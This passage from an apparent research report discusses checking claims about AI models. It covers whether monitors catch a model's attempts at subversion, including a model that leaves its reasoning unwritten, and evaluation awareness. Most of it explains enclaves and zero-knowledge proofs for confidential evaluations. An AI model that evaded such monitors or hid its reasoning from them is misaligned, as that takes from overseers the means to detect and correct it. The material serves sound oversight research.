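| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt | The monitors missed an attempt |
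| Subversive reasoning would be detected | A planted example that the monitors miss | The model doesn't write its reasoning down |

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses these four claims, but Apollo hasn't yet published its findings. The fourth claim has changed slightly. Apollo originally wrote that the reasoning behind subversion would be "detected", but the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes says "detectable". If a monitor could recognise such reasoning but OpenAI had switched it off for some agents, the reasoning would be detectable but not detected. The original wording is better to test because it covers how OpenAI uses its monitors.

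The third claim is the easiest to refute and hardest to confirm. If a model attempted subversion in 10 of a million internal sessions, a random sample of 59 sessions would have only about a 0.06% chance of including one. Evaluators would need to search for attempts deliberately, using monitors whose miss rate they had measured on planted examples.

Every such claim also rests on assumptions about the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify these assumptions. These include that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger, and that the testers got the best performance out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, and that development should stop when they can't. That rule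 might stop nearly all frontier development today. Without accepting that rule, a developer could still list its assumptions next to each claim, along with what would show them to be false.

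## Verifying confidential evaluations with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

The public wants to know that a model actually got its reported score on a given test, but a developer can register a precise claim in advance and still invent the result. An outsider could expose this by rerunning the test, but would need access to both the model and the test. The developer won't release the model because a rival could copy it, and the evaluator won't release the test because the developer could train its next model on it.

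Requests sent through an ordinary account still reach the developer's computers as plain text. The developer can promise not to keep them, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that requests can still leak into training data by accident. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

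### Running a secret test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Remote attestation lets someone check remotely which program the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with its secret key. Anyone with the source code can build the same program, hash it and compare the two hashes. They also send the chip a random number to sign with the hash, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one.

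In the invented filter test, the evaluation would go like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model and the filter. The evaluator publishes a hash of the 200 requests and the grading code.
2. The enclave starts with an open-source program and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a message containing the program's hash and the public half of that key, and both sides check it.
3. Each side encrypts its files so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them.
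4. The enclave hashes the files it received, sends the requests to the model with the filter off and then on, and grades the answers.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the two results, 60 and 12. The enclave publishes it in a public log, deletes everything and shuts down.

A reader who checks the signature and the hashes can confirm both results without seeing the model or the requests.

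Both sides need to know that the software in the enclave won't leak their files, which is hard to check if the developer's code for running the model is also secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer hide parts of that code. The enclave's software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If a chip's secret key leaked, someone could sign false results with it. Researchers have broken enclaves before, for instance by giving the chip false information about where its data is in memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud company has to protect the hardware from physical attacks.

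### A prototype and two pilots

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of this process on Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave couldn't use a graphics chip, the hardware that normally runs language models, so they compressed the model to run on an ordinary processor.

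The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an ordinary graphics chip produced 202. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor against a graphics chip, both without an enclave.) Generating 400 answers of 300 tokens each would take the enclave about 18 hours instead of 10 minutes, but would cost only about $7, which is affordable for a small test.

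On a general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, and the full model scored 58.9% outside it. The enclave probably didn't cause the lower score, because the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs without an enclave.

Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

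The first pilot with a government institute used these chips but no confidential model or test data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 trial, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. The process took 28 minutes. The computers ran for just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

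In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot for a general audience. AVERI tested the model with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose subjects include weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with private prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

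That assurance depends on Google more than it was designed to. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with only open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. A later test could rely less on Google by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

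The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree to put real secrets into one enclave. But the technical report gives no score and no comparison with and without a safety intervention, so the public still has no claimed effect to verify. The model also fitted on one graphics chip, whereas Trask and colleagues say the largest models will need clusters of protected chips, which they haven't yet tried. They put the slowdown at under 5%, but that figure comes from an Nvidia article, not their own measurements.

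### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's signature. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model. In their design, the developer runs the test and publishes the score, a hash of the model's weights, and a proof that a model with that hash produced the score.

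A language model's computation is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a method called sumcheck verifies such sums. Suppose the developer claims that about a million terms (2²⁰) add up to a certain total. In each of 20 rounds, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that has to be consistent with its previous reply. Each round halves the number of terms, until the verifier has one value left to check. A developer that claimed a false total would almost certainly be caught, because it couldn't predict the random numbers.

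Verifying a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow because the developer has to convert the model's arithmetic into operations on whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters.

Later systems are much faster. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM can prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a 2,048-token text in under 15 minutes. But published times vary for the same system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, while Xia and colleagues measured 48 seconds at that size. The 2026 paper also proposes a shortcut that reveals only one path through the network's calculation. It takes milliseconds but presumably gives weaker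 assurance than a proof of every step.

An evaluation needs whole answers, not single passes. DeepProve, which proves an entire answer at once, manages at most 86 tokens a minute on a model with 270 million parameters. A newer system called Attestable supposedly reaches 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion. At the reported speeds, the 400 answers in the invented test would take this long on one machine:

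| Method | Model | Time for 400 answers of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chip, nothing proved | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10 minutes |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | The same model, compressed | 18 hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | More than 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof, DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 23 hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof, Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 38 minutes |

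The comparison is rough because the machines differ. The result in the last row would largely answer the objection about cost, but it comes from a vendor's blog post that nobody has peer-reviewed.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving an evaluation of a large model. It lets an auditor choose texts and get a proof of how well a saved checkpoint does on them, by the measure used in training. The researchers estimated a time of 131 seconds for a 512-token text and a 13-billion-parameter model by timing each type of operation separately on artificial data and adding up the results. The training measure doesn't show how often a model helps with dangerous requests.

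Another drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is that the developer sees the requests in a secret test, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. An evaluator could make the developer publish the model's hash before giving it new requests. The developer couldn't then adjust that model, but it could train the next one on those requests. An enclave can keep the test secret from the developer as well.

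### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither method shows that the test measures the right thing. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Badly worded requests and evaluation awareness can distort a score just as much inside an enclave as outside one. Secrecy makes bad tests harder to notice, because readers can't see the requests. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the evaluator and a regulator therefore agree on the test beforehand. A published verdict from independent experts who had read the requests would also help, as would evidence that scores predict behaviour in real use.

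A developer could also test one model and sell another. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from an enclave too, and attaching a signed statement to each answer that links it to the tested model. Parts of this already exist commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. For a safety filter, the signed statement would also have to cover the filter and its threshold. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses remote attestation to let users check that a guardrail ran.

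South and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation, in which customers challenge the developer to prove that the tested model produced a particular answer. As with regrading transcripts, 59 random challenges would probably expose a developer that secretly used another model for 5% of its answers.

Updating or compressing the model changes its hash, so the old result no longer covers it. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can sign a statement that a compressed model came from a particular full one, but this doesn't show whether the two behave alike. To find that out, the evaluator would have to run at least part of the test on both.

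The grading can be wrong too. An enclave can prove that the agreed grading code ran, but if that code counts a politely worded recipe as a refusal, the signed total will be wrong. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, and secure hardware can't verify human judgement. The remedy is still to regrade a random sample, and the enclave can sign a hash of the answers beforehand so that any later change to them can be detected.

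A valid signature on a good result also doesn't show whether other runs went badly. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the best. All 27 scores could have had valid signatures. Publishing every result automatically would help, but whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off before a run finishes. The public log should therefore record each run before the enclave receives the requests. If the evaluator releases the secret requests only to enclaves that have made this entry, the developer can't run them without leaving a public record.

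For safety training, readers also need to know that the baseline is genuine. A signed statement can show that checkpoint A gave 60 harmful answers and checkpoint B gave 12, but not that the safety training turned A into B. The developer might have picked an unusually bad A. Xia and colleagues describe proofs that each step of training used the declared data and weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours. An embedded evaluator could instead record the hash of each checkpoint during training, which takes less computation but is less rigorous.
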